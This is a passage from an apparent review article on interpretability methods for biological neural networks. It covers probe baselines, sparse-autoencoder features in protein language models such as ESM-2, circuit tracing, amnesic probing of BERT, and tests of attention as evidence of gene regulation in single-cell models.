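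The floor contains only the depths, while scGPT also receives information from the counts. A score above the floor therefore shows that scGPT's activations carry information from the counts, but an untrained copy might carry some of it too. Some of Garg's probes were also nonlinear and could do part of the calculation themselves. Comparisons with random labels and untrained networks are therefore still needed.

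**How headroom disappears.** Sometimes no probe could score well above the floor, however good the network. Garg identifies two ways in which this happens. In *weak target sensitivity*, the variable stops depending on the hidden quantity that the network has to infer, and the floor rises to meet the ceiling. If sequencing is very shallow, for example, 1/*dᵢ* is so much larger than *b* that the depths alone nearly determine *T*. In *weak identification*, the input stops revealing the hidden quantity, and the ceiling falls to meet the floor. Shallow sequencing does this as well, because a few counts are not enough to estimate *b*. Garg proves a limit for each case:

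headroom ≤ E[*L*² Var(*Z* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

headroom ≤ *M*² MI(*X*; *Z* | *O*) / (2 Var(*T*)).

*Z* is the hidden quantity and *X* is the extra evidence in the full input. *L* is the steepest rate at which *T* changes with *Z*, *M* is the most that *Z* can change *T*, and MI is the mutual information between *X* and *Z* given *O*. The first limit goes to zero as *L* does, and the second goes to zero as the extra evidence becomes uninformative. Garg varied the two causes separately in simulated cells, and either one was enough to remove the headroom.

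A falling ceiling can make a network look worse than it is. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of 32 scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the network has to infer how much their true effects differ, because it isn't given that information. A probe for the studies' combined precision scored 0.64 on data like the training data and 0.40 on data with noisier studies. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier data contained less information to represent. The share recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score doesn't show that the network's representation had broken down.

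This method is limited because the result depends on what the researcher counts as a simple input. For example, Garg's floor for the Othello board rises from 0.62 to 0.80 as the description of the moves becomes richer, even though the description never includes a flipped disc. He recommends choosing the baseline before seeing any probe scores, or reporting several baselines of increasing richness.

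Floors and ceilings for real data are also estimates. If either is too low, the share recovered comes out too high. Garg's estimates came close to the exact values in two simulated settings, but no exact values exist for the real cells. The share also becomes unstable when there is little headroom. With a floor of 0.96 and a ceiling of 1, a probe score of 0.97 recovers 25% of the headroom and a score of 0.95 recovers −25%. The work is a new, single-author preprint, and other researchers have had little time to check the scGPT figures.

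### Searching thousands of features

A probe tests one variable at a time, but a study that compares an SAE's dictionary with a database of concepts may make millions of comparisons and report the best ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recalls a well-known warning from neuroscience, a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and if researchers test each one separately, some will appear to respond by chance.

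The numbers are larger for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features each on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Comparing every feature in one of these SAEs with 300 concepts would take about 22 million tests. If one test in a thousand produces a match by chance, the search will produce about 22,000 false matches, or more than 70 per concept. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match below 5%, each match would have to be good enough that chance would produce it only about twice in a billion tests.

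That correction is stricter than necessary when many features resemble each other. Researchers can instead choose the best feature for each concept on one part of the data and report its score on another part, so that the selection doesn't inflate the score. Or they can shuffle the concept labels, repeat the whole search and record the best score. If the best feature for a real concept scores 0.40 and the best for shuffled labels typically scores 0.35, the evidence is the difference of 0.05. As with control tasks, the shuffle should preserve any pattern that could produce a match by itself, such as labels occurring in long runs.

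None of this rules out a real but uninteresting correlation. A feature that responds to one common word may match a grammatical concept in every sample of text, because the word and the concept really do occur together. With enough data, even a very weak correlation will pass the strictest correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives, which takes more than ruling out luck.

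### Variables that hardly show

These comparisons guard against reading too much into a match, but researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a variable because it has little effect on the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which a small network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of zeros and ones. The easy question could be answered from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the other required a highly nonlinear calculation. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even for lists it had never seen, and its last layer read both answers with a linear classifier.

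In the layer just before the output, the easy answer still accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. Most units responded mainly to the easy answer, and even those with information about the hard one usually responded more strongly to the easy one. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed clear clusters for the easy answer and no clear sign of the hard one. Someone who relied on this analysis would have missed the hard answer, which was half of what the network computed.

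Comparisons between networks went wrong in the same way. Researchers often judge whether two networks are alike by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. By this measure, a network that answered both questions looked very similar to one that answered only the easy question and very different from one that answered only the hard question. Networks trained on several hard questions even looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy questions, which couldn't answer the hard ones at all.

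Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. One is that networks usually learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the activations. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. The other is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can divide up the possible inputs differently, producing activation patterns that no simple transformation converts into one another. Features that are common in the data also get more of the variance. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations may have the same bias, since the SAEs trained on Korznikov's artificial data mostly found the most common directions.

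In principle, the activations need not resemble the computation. Lampinen and colleagues' example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get the correct intermediate value. Without the key, the numbers look unrelated to the calculation, and a linear probe would find nothing useful in them. For networks, this is a thought experiment, and nobody has reported one that learned to work this way. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues think similar limits may lead brains and networks to use simpler formats.

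A low score or a small share of the variance is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a variable, and a high score is not enough to show that it does. If a match beats all the baselines, researchers can conclude only that a particular probe or feature recovers the variable from the trained network better than those baselines can account for. For scGPT, even if the 57% figure held up, it wouldn't show whether the model uses the information when it makes a prediction, because Garg's method never changes the activations.

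## Matching protein-model features to known biology

Proteins offer some of the richest ground truth for checking a network's features. Biologists have recorded the binding sites, active sites and families of hundreds of thousands of proteins, and several groups have found features in protein language models that closely match these records. Researchers have much less evidence about how the models use these features, and the most detailed circuit study below covers only two proteins.

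### Predicting hidden amino acids

Protein language models read a protein's chain of amino acids as text, and each position in the chain is a *residue*. Most of the studies below examine ESM-2, a family of transformers that learn by filling gaps. Training hides about 15% of the residues at random, and at every gap the model gives each possible amino acid a probability. The weights then change so as to reduce

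loss = −log *p*(correct amino acid | visible residues).

Assigning equal probability to all 20 amino acids gives a loss of 3.0, and assigning 0.5 to the correct one gives a loss of 0.69. ESM-2 can use residues on both sides of a masked position, whereas the Othello network receives only earlier moves.

Predicting masked residues could teach a model about binding sites because evolution tends to preserve those sites. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor form a *family*. Many positions change over time, but a mutation that stops a protein from binding its partner usually harms the organism, so the residues of the binding site stay nearly the same across the family. A model that recognises the family can then predict those residues correctly when they are masked. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein models mainly store evolutionary patterns of this kind and have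 not learned the underlying physics. A model might therefore predict the residues of a binding site without representing that anything binds there.

### Scoring one feature against Swiss-Prot

Swiss-Prot is the part of the protein database UniProt that curators have reviewed. Its entries mark which residues belong to a binding site, a *motif* (a short pattern of residues) or a *domain* (a longer section that forms a structural or functional unit). Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2, which has six layers and 320 activations per residue. Each SAE had 10,240 features. The researchers compared these with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts in 50,000 proteins:

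1. They divided each feature's activations by its highest value in the 50,000 proteins, so that all features ran from 0 to 1.
2. They counted a feature as "on" above a threshold, trying 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
3. They calculated *precision*, the share of "on" residues that carry the annotation, and *recall*, the share of annotated domains in which the feature is on for at least one residue.
4. They combined the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and kept the best threshold.
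5. They accepted a match if F1 was above 0.5 in one half of the proteins and again in the other half.

Feature 7653 activates on two residues in the domain that defines tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test data contained 45 of these proteins. The feature was active only inside these domains, so its precision was 1. But the domains are hundreds of residues long, and the feature covered only 1.1% of their residues. If recall were counted by residue, F1 would be about 0.02 (2 × 1 × 0.011 / 1.011). Both recall and F1 are 1 when recall is counted by domain.

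Simon and Zou had a good reason to count by domain, since a feature that picks out two particular residues is more specific than the annotation. But the perfect score shows only that the feature reliably indicates this kind of domain. The feature doesn't mark where the domain begins and ends, and the score doesn't show what the two residues do.

Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original units. Much of that difference comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 32 times as many features as the layer has units. At most 25% of the features and 14% of the units in a layer matched. The number of different concepts matched is more informative, and it rose from 15 with the units to 143 with the features.

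Simon and Zou also shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and repeated the procedure. No feature from the shuffled model matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. The difference is much clearer than the one Heap and colleagues found with automatic descriptions of text features. The Swiss-Prot matches must depend on what ESM-2 learned, not only on the letters in its input.

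A feature can pass an F1 threshold of 0.5 and still get a misleading label. Three features matched the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to these receptors. The other two respond to beta barrels in general and passed because the receptors' barrels are among them. If the lowest-scoring feature found every receptor, its precision was 0.611 / (2 − 0.611), or 0.44, so more than half of the residues on which it was active lay outside the annotated barrels.

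### Larger models and other kinds of label

Other groups soon applied SAEs to protein models. InterProt (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers eight layers of the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, with 4,096 features per layer. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues reported biologically interpretable features in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year. *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) classes both projects, along with InterPLM, as descriptive evidence that protein models contain features for motifs, structural elements and whole families.

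Database labels are often coarser than the features, so Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used the shape of the protein instead. They described the 21 residues around each position by 44 numbers, most of them about how the chain bends, twists and contacts itself. For each SAE feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active. In the fourth layer, 93% of features had a statistically significant link with local shape, but most of the links were weak. Average precision, which is about 0.01 for a random guess and 1 for a perfect classifier, was below 0.3 for 82% of the significant features and above 0.6 for only 6%.

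The shapes separated some features that share a database label. Four features matched the same domain, found in histidine kinases and related proteins, but each was active on a different part of it. AlphaFold, another neural network, predicted the shapes. Like ESM-2, it relies on evolutionary patterns in protein sequences, so the two could agree even where both are wrong. Setlur and colleagues acknowledged this possible circularity and repeated part of the analysis on a small set of experimentally determined structures.

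In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) examined Boltz-2, which predicts the structures proteins form with other molecules. Boltz-2 has activations for every pair of residues as well as for single residues, and PairSAE reconstructs both from one dictionary. At one layer, 29.1% of the annotated concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 0.8% for the units of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. The two figures come from different models and methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much the SAE contributed. Migliorini and colleagues report neither an untrained control nor an intervention.

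GPT-5 wrote descriptions of all 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the features that best distinguish the main classes of enzyme and noted that their descriptions agree with textbook biochemistry. For enzymes that use water to break bonds, for example, the top feature's description mentions the arrangement of three residues that often carries out this reaction. But GPT-5's training data almost certainly include textbook biochemistry, so the agreement could come from what GPT-5 learned in training rather than from the feature.

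Simon and Zou tested such descriptions more directly by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 InterPLM features, then use its descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. But Claude also had each protein's name, family and known functions, so a description that did little more than name a family could have scored well.

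In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general chat model to predict protein structures and then answer questions about what the proteins do. The model receives its input from ESMC. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations that the model stores for each residue and reads when it answers. They compared these features with 562 residue annotations and 8,714 whole-protein annotations. A feature received a label only if it predicted the annotation in new proteins better than the control, an untrained dictionary of the same size. By this rule, 13.7% of the features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

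The control shows that an arbitrary set of 16,384 directions would not have received as many labels. It can't replace Simon and Zou's shuffled network, because the untrained dictionary still received activations from a trained model. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain and activate on a few residues in each member. About one in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96) or the cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75). Lu and colleagues didn't test any of these features by intervention.

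### Detecting a binding site or recognising a family

A feature that matches zinc-binding sites with an F1 of 0.9 might respond to zinc binding wherever it occurs, or it might respond to a short pattern that surrounds the site in a few large families. Two kinds of protein would distinguish these explanations: unrelated proteins that bind zinc through a different pattern, and family members that have kept the pattern but lost the ability to bind. A random sample of a database may contain few of either. Curators also often extend an annotation from one well-studied protein to its relatives because their sequences are similar, so recognising families raises a feature's score.

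Lu and colleagues provide a comparison, although with trained probes instead of SAE features. Their probes predicted annotations of single residues from the activations of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Annotation | Training and test proteins may share families | Test proteins come from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Binding site | 0.966 | 0.292 |
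| Active site | 0.944 | 0.154 |
| Motif | 0.849 | 0.486 |
| Domain | 0.618 | 0.513 |

A random guess would score roughly the share of residues that carry the annotation, which is small for binding sites, so 0.292 may be well above chance. Even so, the nearly perfect score depended heavily on having related proteins in the training data. A single feature might transfer to new families better than a probe does, because a probe can combine whatever family-specific clues work in its training data. Testing features on separate families would settle this, but InterPLM split its data into two random halves.

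The other test uses single mutations, including 699 that UniProt lists as known to abolish or reduce a protein's activity. When Lu and colleagues applied these one at a time, RumiFold's output changed for 12%, compared with 7% for 475 mutations with no known effect. Some of the damaged proteins still work, only less well, so an unchanged output isn't always wrong. But the small difference suggests that RumiFold relies largely on what a mutant still shares with its protein family.

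Family resemblance is also enough to score well on common benchmarks. Hu, Cheng and colleagues used ESMC's features to assign bacterial and archaeal enzymes to 161 subclasses. A linear classifier given only a list of each protein's 64 strongest features was right 78.9% of the time, and 85.6% when also given their strengths. BLASTp, a standard search for similar sequences, was right 80.5% of the time.

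The researchers then withheld one subclass at a time and asked only which of the seven main classes each enzyme belonged to. The classifier with the feature lists was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for one that used three-letter sequence fragments and 14.3% for random guessing. The features must therefore contain information that carries over to other subclasses. But distantly related enzymes can belong to different subclasses, so this result doesn't show whether the information reflects enzyme chemistry or ancestry either.

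### Steering and restoring activations

Simon and Zou also changed some features to see whether ESM-2 uses them. They split the activations *x* into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, changed the strength of one feature from *f* to *α*, and put the error back. The result is

*x*′ = *x* + (*α* − *f*)*d*,

where *d* is the feature's direction. Restoring the error ensures that the SAE's mistakes don't affect the result.

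The researchers chose an easily checked pattern in collagen, where the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position. Three features activate on these repeats. The researchers gave ESM-2 a short chain with one glycine and a gap three places later, then raised the three features only at the glycine. The probability of glycine also rose in the gap. For comparison, they raised three features that match glycine in general, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. These changed the prediction only at the position where they were raised. In a longer chain with several gaps, the effect of the collagen features faded out around the fifth gap.

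ESM-2 therefore uses the collagen features to predict the repeat, at least in the few short sequences that Simon and Zou tried. A feature that closely matched glycine didn't have the same influence. The experiment didn't test binding-site features, which would be harder to steer convincingly because nobody can tell from the predicted amino acids alone whether a protein will bind its partner.

To test what RumiFold's answers about protein function depend on, Lu and colleagues replaced the catalytic residues of 1,448 enzymes, and the residues next to them, with the amino acid alanine. RumiFold stopped classifying 32% of the proteins as catalytic, compared with 3% when they replaced random residues. They then kept the mutated sequence but restored the original activations at the catalytic residues, which recovered 90% of the lost answers. Restoring the same number of activations elsewhere recovered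 3%. This shows that the information RumiFold stores at the catalytic residues affects its answers.

They also tried to add functions by editing the model's activations. For each of five functions, they subtracted the average activations of proteins without the function from the average for proteins with it, then added the difference to the activations of proteins that lacked it. RumiFold then listed RNA binding for 76% of the proteins and calcium binding for 46%, but ATP binding for only 9%. Adding a random direction of the same size never produced the intended term. The edits also removed many of the proteins' original terms, leaving only 14–57% of them, compared with 84–89% with a random direction.

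In a related test, removing a function's direction from RumiFold's representations of proteins that have the function left 88% of its answers unchanged. Such directions are enough to influence an answer, but most answers in this test didn't depend on them.

### Tracing a circuit in two proteins

Nainani and colleagues also traced how features in different layers of ESM-2 affect one another during *contact prediction*, the task of identifying which pairs of residues touch when a protein folds. They chose two proteins for which the model's accuracy jumps when a few more residues are revealed. For the bacterial enzyme MetXA, revealing two residues raised the score for recovered contacts from 0.02 to 0.58. Such cases are ideal for patching because nearly identical inputs produce very different results.

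The researchers used the InterProt SAEs. For each of about 13 million combinations of feature and residue, they measured how much the score dropped when they replaced the activation with its value from the poor run. They then kept only the most important combinations at their good values. For MetXA, 2,401 of them, or 0.022%, were enough to preserve 70% of the good score.

The important features in layer 4 responded to short motifs, while those in layers 8 and 12 responded to domains. For example, one layer 4 feature activates two positions before an isoleucine. In MetXA, it activated at residue 131 once the isoleucine at 133 became visible.

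Nainani and colleagues used path patching to test whether the motif features affect contact prediction through the domain features. They set a motif feature to its value from the poor run and recorded the resulting value of a domain feature. In a fresh good run, they then changed only that domain feature to the recorded value. The drop in the score measures how much the motif feature affects the prediction through that domain feature. Several motif features affected the prediction through a feature for the alpha/beta-hydrolase fold, which MetXA has. This is evidence about the order of steps in the computation as well as which information ESM-2 uses.

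The experiment also shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its causal role. In layer 8, removing the one important feature labelled with MetXA's own domain lowered the part of the score that the layer's features had to explain by about 9.5%. Removing four labelled with other domains lowered it by 38%, or about 9.5% each. Many of the study's labels are good by the usual standard, since about three quarters of 23 domain labels separated proteins with the domain from proteins without it almost perfectly. Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 compares MetXA with related folds, but the features may instead respond to some shared property that none of the labels describes.

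The circuit is incomplete, partly because the InterProt SAEs cover only every fourth layer. The SAEs also fail to reconstruct some of the model's activity. In the second protein, an enzyme that untangles DNA, the unreconstructed part of the layer-8 activations was about enough by itself to reach the 70% target. Nainani and colleagues stress that the connections they found are inside the model and are not evidence of biochemical mechanisms. They suggest cross-layer transcoders, which can link features across layers, as one way to get a fuller circuit, and a later paper, *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, uses that method. Other work studies different behaviour, including how protein models detect repeated segments (*Induction Meets Biology*, 2026) and how a model begins a protein (*Retrieval and competition*, 2026).

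Setlur and colleagues found that gradually removing one matched, shape-related feature from the smallest ESM-2 steadily reduced the predicted contacts between residues at intermediate distances along the chain.

Lu and colleagues removed attention heads from a version of RumiFold trained only to predict structure. Removing the four heads whose patterns best matched the true contacts reduced structural accuracy from 0.836 to 0.677, whereas removing four random heads left it at 0.832. But when they removed 32 or more heads, removing the worst-matching ones did at least as much damage as removing the best-matching ones. The best-matching heads were therefore important, but relying on them alone would miss others that also contribute.

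### Predicting missing annotations

A feature sometimes activates where the database has no annotation, and the scoring counts this as an error. If a feature is active on 100 residues and 80 carry the annotation, its measured precision is 0.80. If 15 of the remaining 20 are real sites that nobody has recorded, its true precision is 0.95.

Simon and Zou found a convincing case of a feature identifying a missing annotation. The feature activates on a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot annotates this motif in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. The remaining protein had a very similar stretch of residues, and InterPro, a database that combines several other resources, lists a Nudix motif for it. Another feature pointed to a missing domain annotation in the same way. A third suggested where certain sugar-transferring enzymes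 bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but those predictions still need experimental tests.

Correct predictions like these directly support a claim about biology, because whether a protein contains a Nudix box doesn't depend on how ESM-2 works. A feature that only detected the protein family would have made the same correct prediction. The result strengthens the feature's label, since the feature worked on a protein whose Nudix box was not annotated in Swiss-Prot, but it doesn't show which steps produced the feature's activation.

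The strength of the biological evidence depends on how the prediction is checked. InterPro often recognises domains from family patterns in the sequence, so it could make the same mistake as a feature that relies on those patterns. A laboratory experiment is a more independent check. Simon and Zou present selected examples, so estimating a success rate would require checking a random sample of all the unannotated sites that a feature predicts.

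Results for the protein TMEM68 come closer to an independent test. Experiments published in 2023 showed that it makes a type of fat and loses this ability when a particular histidine mutates. Lu and colleagues had excluded TMEM68 and its relatives from most of RumiFold's training on function. A very similar cattle protein remained in the last training stage, but without any label for its function or active site. When RumiFold described TMEM68's function, the same histidine received 11% of the model's attention, more than any of the other 323 residues. Erasing the stored activations for that histidine lowered RumiFold's probability of calling the protein catalytic from 0.85 to 0.65.

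Lu and colleagues don't present this as a discovery, because a comparison with related enzymes would have identified the same histidine. They also say that RumiFold's attention doesn't find active sites in general. Across 369 enzymes, it distinguished annotated sites from other residues only about as well as a measure of how deeply each residue is buried in the protein.

They also offer an untested prediction. RumiFold's written answer describes the mouse version of DORIP1, a protein that binds a dopamine receptor, as an enzyme that cuts other proteins. The answer depends mainly on a cysteine and, more weakly, on a histidine next to it in the predicted structure. A separate classifier built on RumiFold gave this function a low score. An experiment could show whether DORIP1 cuts other proteins, but finding out how RumiFold reached its answer would take further interventions on the model.

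## Testing whether a model uses the matched information

Simon and Zou's collagen experiment was convincing because the known repeat determined in advance where glycine should become more likely. Testing whether a model uses information requires a prediction like this, made before anyone intervenes on the network.

Suppose a feature in a single-cell model matches the activity of GATA1, a protein that switches on haemoglobin genes in developing red blood cells. The test has four steps:

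1. *Predict the change.* If the model uses the feature as a measure of GATA1 activity, lowering it should lower the expression that the model predicts for haemoglobin genes.
2. *Intervene.* Lower the feature to a value it takes in real cells without GATA1 activity.
3. *Compare with random edits.* Make several random changes of the same size at the same layer.
4. *Check the other outputs.* Predictions for genes that GATA1 doesn't regulate should stay where they were.

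The last two steps combine into one number,

specific effect = (*M* − *U*) − (*M*ᵣ − *U*ᵣ),

where *M* is the average fall in the outputs that should move, *U* is the fall in those that should not, and the subscript r marks the random edits. If haemoglobin genes fall by 0.30 and the others by 0.05, while random edits lower them by 0.04 and 0.03, the specific effect is 0.24.

The choice of "other" genes matters because the feature might actually represent "young red blood cell", in which case lowering it would also lower haemoglobin. The comparison should therefore include genes that are active in young red blood cells but that GATA1 doesn't control.

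### Erasing grammar from BERT

The best-known case in which probe accuracy and use came apart is from language. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a language model that fills in masked words much as ESM-2 fills in masked residues. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the activations, then erased the directions that it relied on:

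*x*′ = *x* − Σ (*x* · *wᵢ*)*wᵢ*,

where the *w*'s are perpendicular directions of length 1. They trained a new classifier on what remained, erased its directions too, and continued until no linear classifier could beat a constant guess. BERT then had to predict words from the remaining activations.

For comparison, the researchers erased the same number of random directions. In a second control, they supplied the correct labels separately and retrained the prediction layer. If losing the labels had hurt the layer's performance, this should restore it.

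Erasing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than random erasure did. Erasing information about where phrases begin and end did no damage, although probes could detect these boundaries well. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT depended on a property.

The random control was essential for dependency relations, which link each word to the word it modifies. Erasing information about them meant removing most of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random dimensions also ruined most of the predictions. Without the control, the whole drop in performance would have looked like evidence that BERT relies on dependency relations.

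The method erases only information that a linear classifier can extract, so BERT might still use phrase boundaries in some nonlinear form.

### Attention and gene regulation

Single-cell models allow a further check, because biologists can switch off a gene in real cells and measure which other genes change. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, February 2026) used such experiments to test a common way of interpreting scGPT and Geneformer. Geneformer is a transformer that receives a cell's genes in order of their activity. In both models, attention heads assign weights to pairs of genes. Many researchers average these weights over heads and cells and read a high average as a sign that one gene regulates the other.

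The attention weights do match known regulation. In Geneformer's layer 15, they picked out pairs from TRRUST, a database of proteins and the genes they switch on or off, with an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC is the chance that a true pair ranks above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the knockdown experiments, attention did about as well as correlation at predicting which genes would change. For each of 280 genes that biologists had switched off in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention score and checked whether the genes whose activity changed came near the top. Attention in layer 13, which had best matched TRRUST in separate brain data, scored 0.704. Ranking by correlation with the switched-off gene's activity scored 0.703. Ranking by each gene's variance scored 0.881 on a smaller set of 151 knockdowns.

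Variance ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene the biologists switched off, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which others. It scores well because a gene whose activity varies a lot is more likely to show a detectable change after any disturbance. A combination of variance, average activity and the share of cells in which a gene goes undetected scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004.

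A null result like this could mean that the test was too weak. The July *BMC Genomics* version of Kendiukhov (2026), *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, therefore adds simulated cells with known regulation. In these cells, information about pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But the simulation rescaled the genes so that variance was useless for prediction, which left far more room for improvement than real cells do. This shows that the procedure can detect a strong signal, but it might still miss a weak one when the AUROC is already 0.895.

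The July version also emphasizes the difference between the two ground truths more. A protein may directly control a gene that hardly changes when the protein disappears, because other controls compensate. Losing a protein may also strongly change a gene that it affects only through a long chain of intermediates. Attention could therefore contain information about direct regulation and still be useless for predicting knockdown effects.

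Whether attention outperforms correlation also varies between experiments. When biologists switched genes on instead of off in K562 cells, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. In 1,167 knockdowns in retinal cells, attention in layer 15 scored 0.747 and correlation 0.658. But variance scored 0.866 in the retinal cells, and adding attention to the three simple measures raised their joint score of 0.942 by only 0.0001. Attention apparently did better than correlation there because it tracked which genes change easily.

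### Removing the "regulatory" heads

None of this changed the network. Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each matched TRRUST, removed some of them and recalculated the knockdown score.

| Removed from Geneformer | Fall in AUROC from 0.704 |
|---|---|
| 50 heads that best matched TRRUST | 0.0021 (not significant) |
| 10 random heads | 0.0029 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 (not significant) |
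| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| Perceptrons in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| Perceptron in layer 8 | 0.0053 |

The February preprint concludes from the result for 20 random heads that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, but the table doesn't support that. Removing 50 random heads had no measurable effect, and only one of three earlier random draws had a significant effect. The outcome seems to depend on which heads are drawn.

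The exact zeros suggest a more basic problem. The starting score of 0.704 is layer 13's score. If the scores after removal also came from layer 13's attention weights, no change later in the network could have affected them, including the removal of layer 13's own perceptron, which acts after its heads. The zeros would then be guaranteed, and would not be evidence that other parts had taken over. The same problem could affect the 50 top-ranked heads, since the match with TRRUST is strongest in late layers. In contrast, of 20 heads drawn at random from 18 layers, about 14 would come before layer 13 and could affect the score.

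The July version repeats the experiment in scGPT with several random draws, but measures how well the remaining attention recovers TRRUST. Removing the 20 best-matching heads lowered the score by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells. Removing 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 in the same cell types, with standard deviations of 0.041 to 0.054 across draws. On this evidence, the best-matching heads are neither more nor less important than others.

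### Which outcome counts as use

Neither score is an output of the model. Geneformer outputs predictions about genes, while the knockdown score measures how well its attention weights agree with an experiment. A head could be vital to Geneformer's predictions without affecting that agreement.

Kendiukhov did measure the outputs in one experiment, to check that the edits had taken effect. Making the ten heads that best matched TRRUST spread their attention evenly over all genes moved the model's outputs 23 times as far as doing the same to ten random heads. The paper takes this as proof that the edits were strong enough and the network redundant. But it is the more relevant result for learning what Geneformer uses to make its predictions, and it suggests that those predictions do depend on the heads that match TRRUST.

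It is still weak evidence that Geneformer uses gene regulation. The shift was small in absolute terms, with a cosine distance of 0.021, where 0 means no change in direction. The ten heads may also have had more influence only because they are closer to the output. Flattening random heads from the same layers would have tested this. Most importantly, the experiment measured how far the outputs moved, but not which outputs moved. If a head represents GATA1's control of haemoglobin, flattening it should change the predictions for haemoglobin genes in particular.

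Another approach starts from the model's output. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) point out that attention weights are the same whichever output a researcher wants to explain. They instead used a method that works backwards through the network to divide one chosen output among the input genes. They simulated cells with 128 genes and known regulation so that the ground truth would be complete. They then trained scGPT on these cells, together with a second network that predicts the effects of changing a gene.

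Their results depended on what they compared the method's performance with. In one test the researchers pretended to know only which of the six most strongly changed genes were direct targets. The method recovered these targets much better than it recovered randomly chosen genes, but it did no better on the real network than on rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of regulators and targets. It had found genes that respond strongly without distinguishing direct from indirect responses. The same confusion made variance look so good in K562 cells.

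### Effects of single features

Kendiukhov (2026) returned to Geneformer in March with *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, this time using sparse autoencoders instead of attention heads. Kendiukhov switched off 120 features one at a time in 200 K562 cells and recorded how features in all later layers responded. The later feature became weaker in 80% of the 52,116 effects above a set threshold.

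Some of these effects match textbook biology. Switching off a feature for DNA repair in the first layer strongly weakened a layer 6 feature for the kinetochore, the structure a dividing cell uses to pull its chromosomes apart. Real cells with damaged DNA stop dividing, and the kinetochore is involved in the checkpoint that stops them. Kendiukhov also cites a companion study in which single features had specific effects on the model's outputs, with a median specificity of 2.36 times.

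The March results are compatible with the February ones because they concern different components and a different outcome. The March results show that features in Geneformer depend on one another, but it is less clear whether those dependencies are specific. The paper calls the network of effects dense, and switching off a single feature for Golgi organisation changed more than 8,000 others. Of the effects between labelled features, 52.9% linked features that share at least one biological term. However, some pairs share more than 100 terms, so the lists of terms are long and many unrelated features would also have a term in common.

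The features are also a poor guide to causes in real cells. The traced effects matched the direction found in knockdown experiments 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. As with the ESM-2 circuit, the traced effects are causal inside the model, not in the cell.

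### How interventions mislead

**Other parts may compensate for a removed one.** Suppose two heads each write a 1 when GATA1 is active, and a later layer responds if their sum is at least 1. Removing one head doesn't change the response, so both must be removed to show that the network uses the information.

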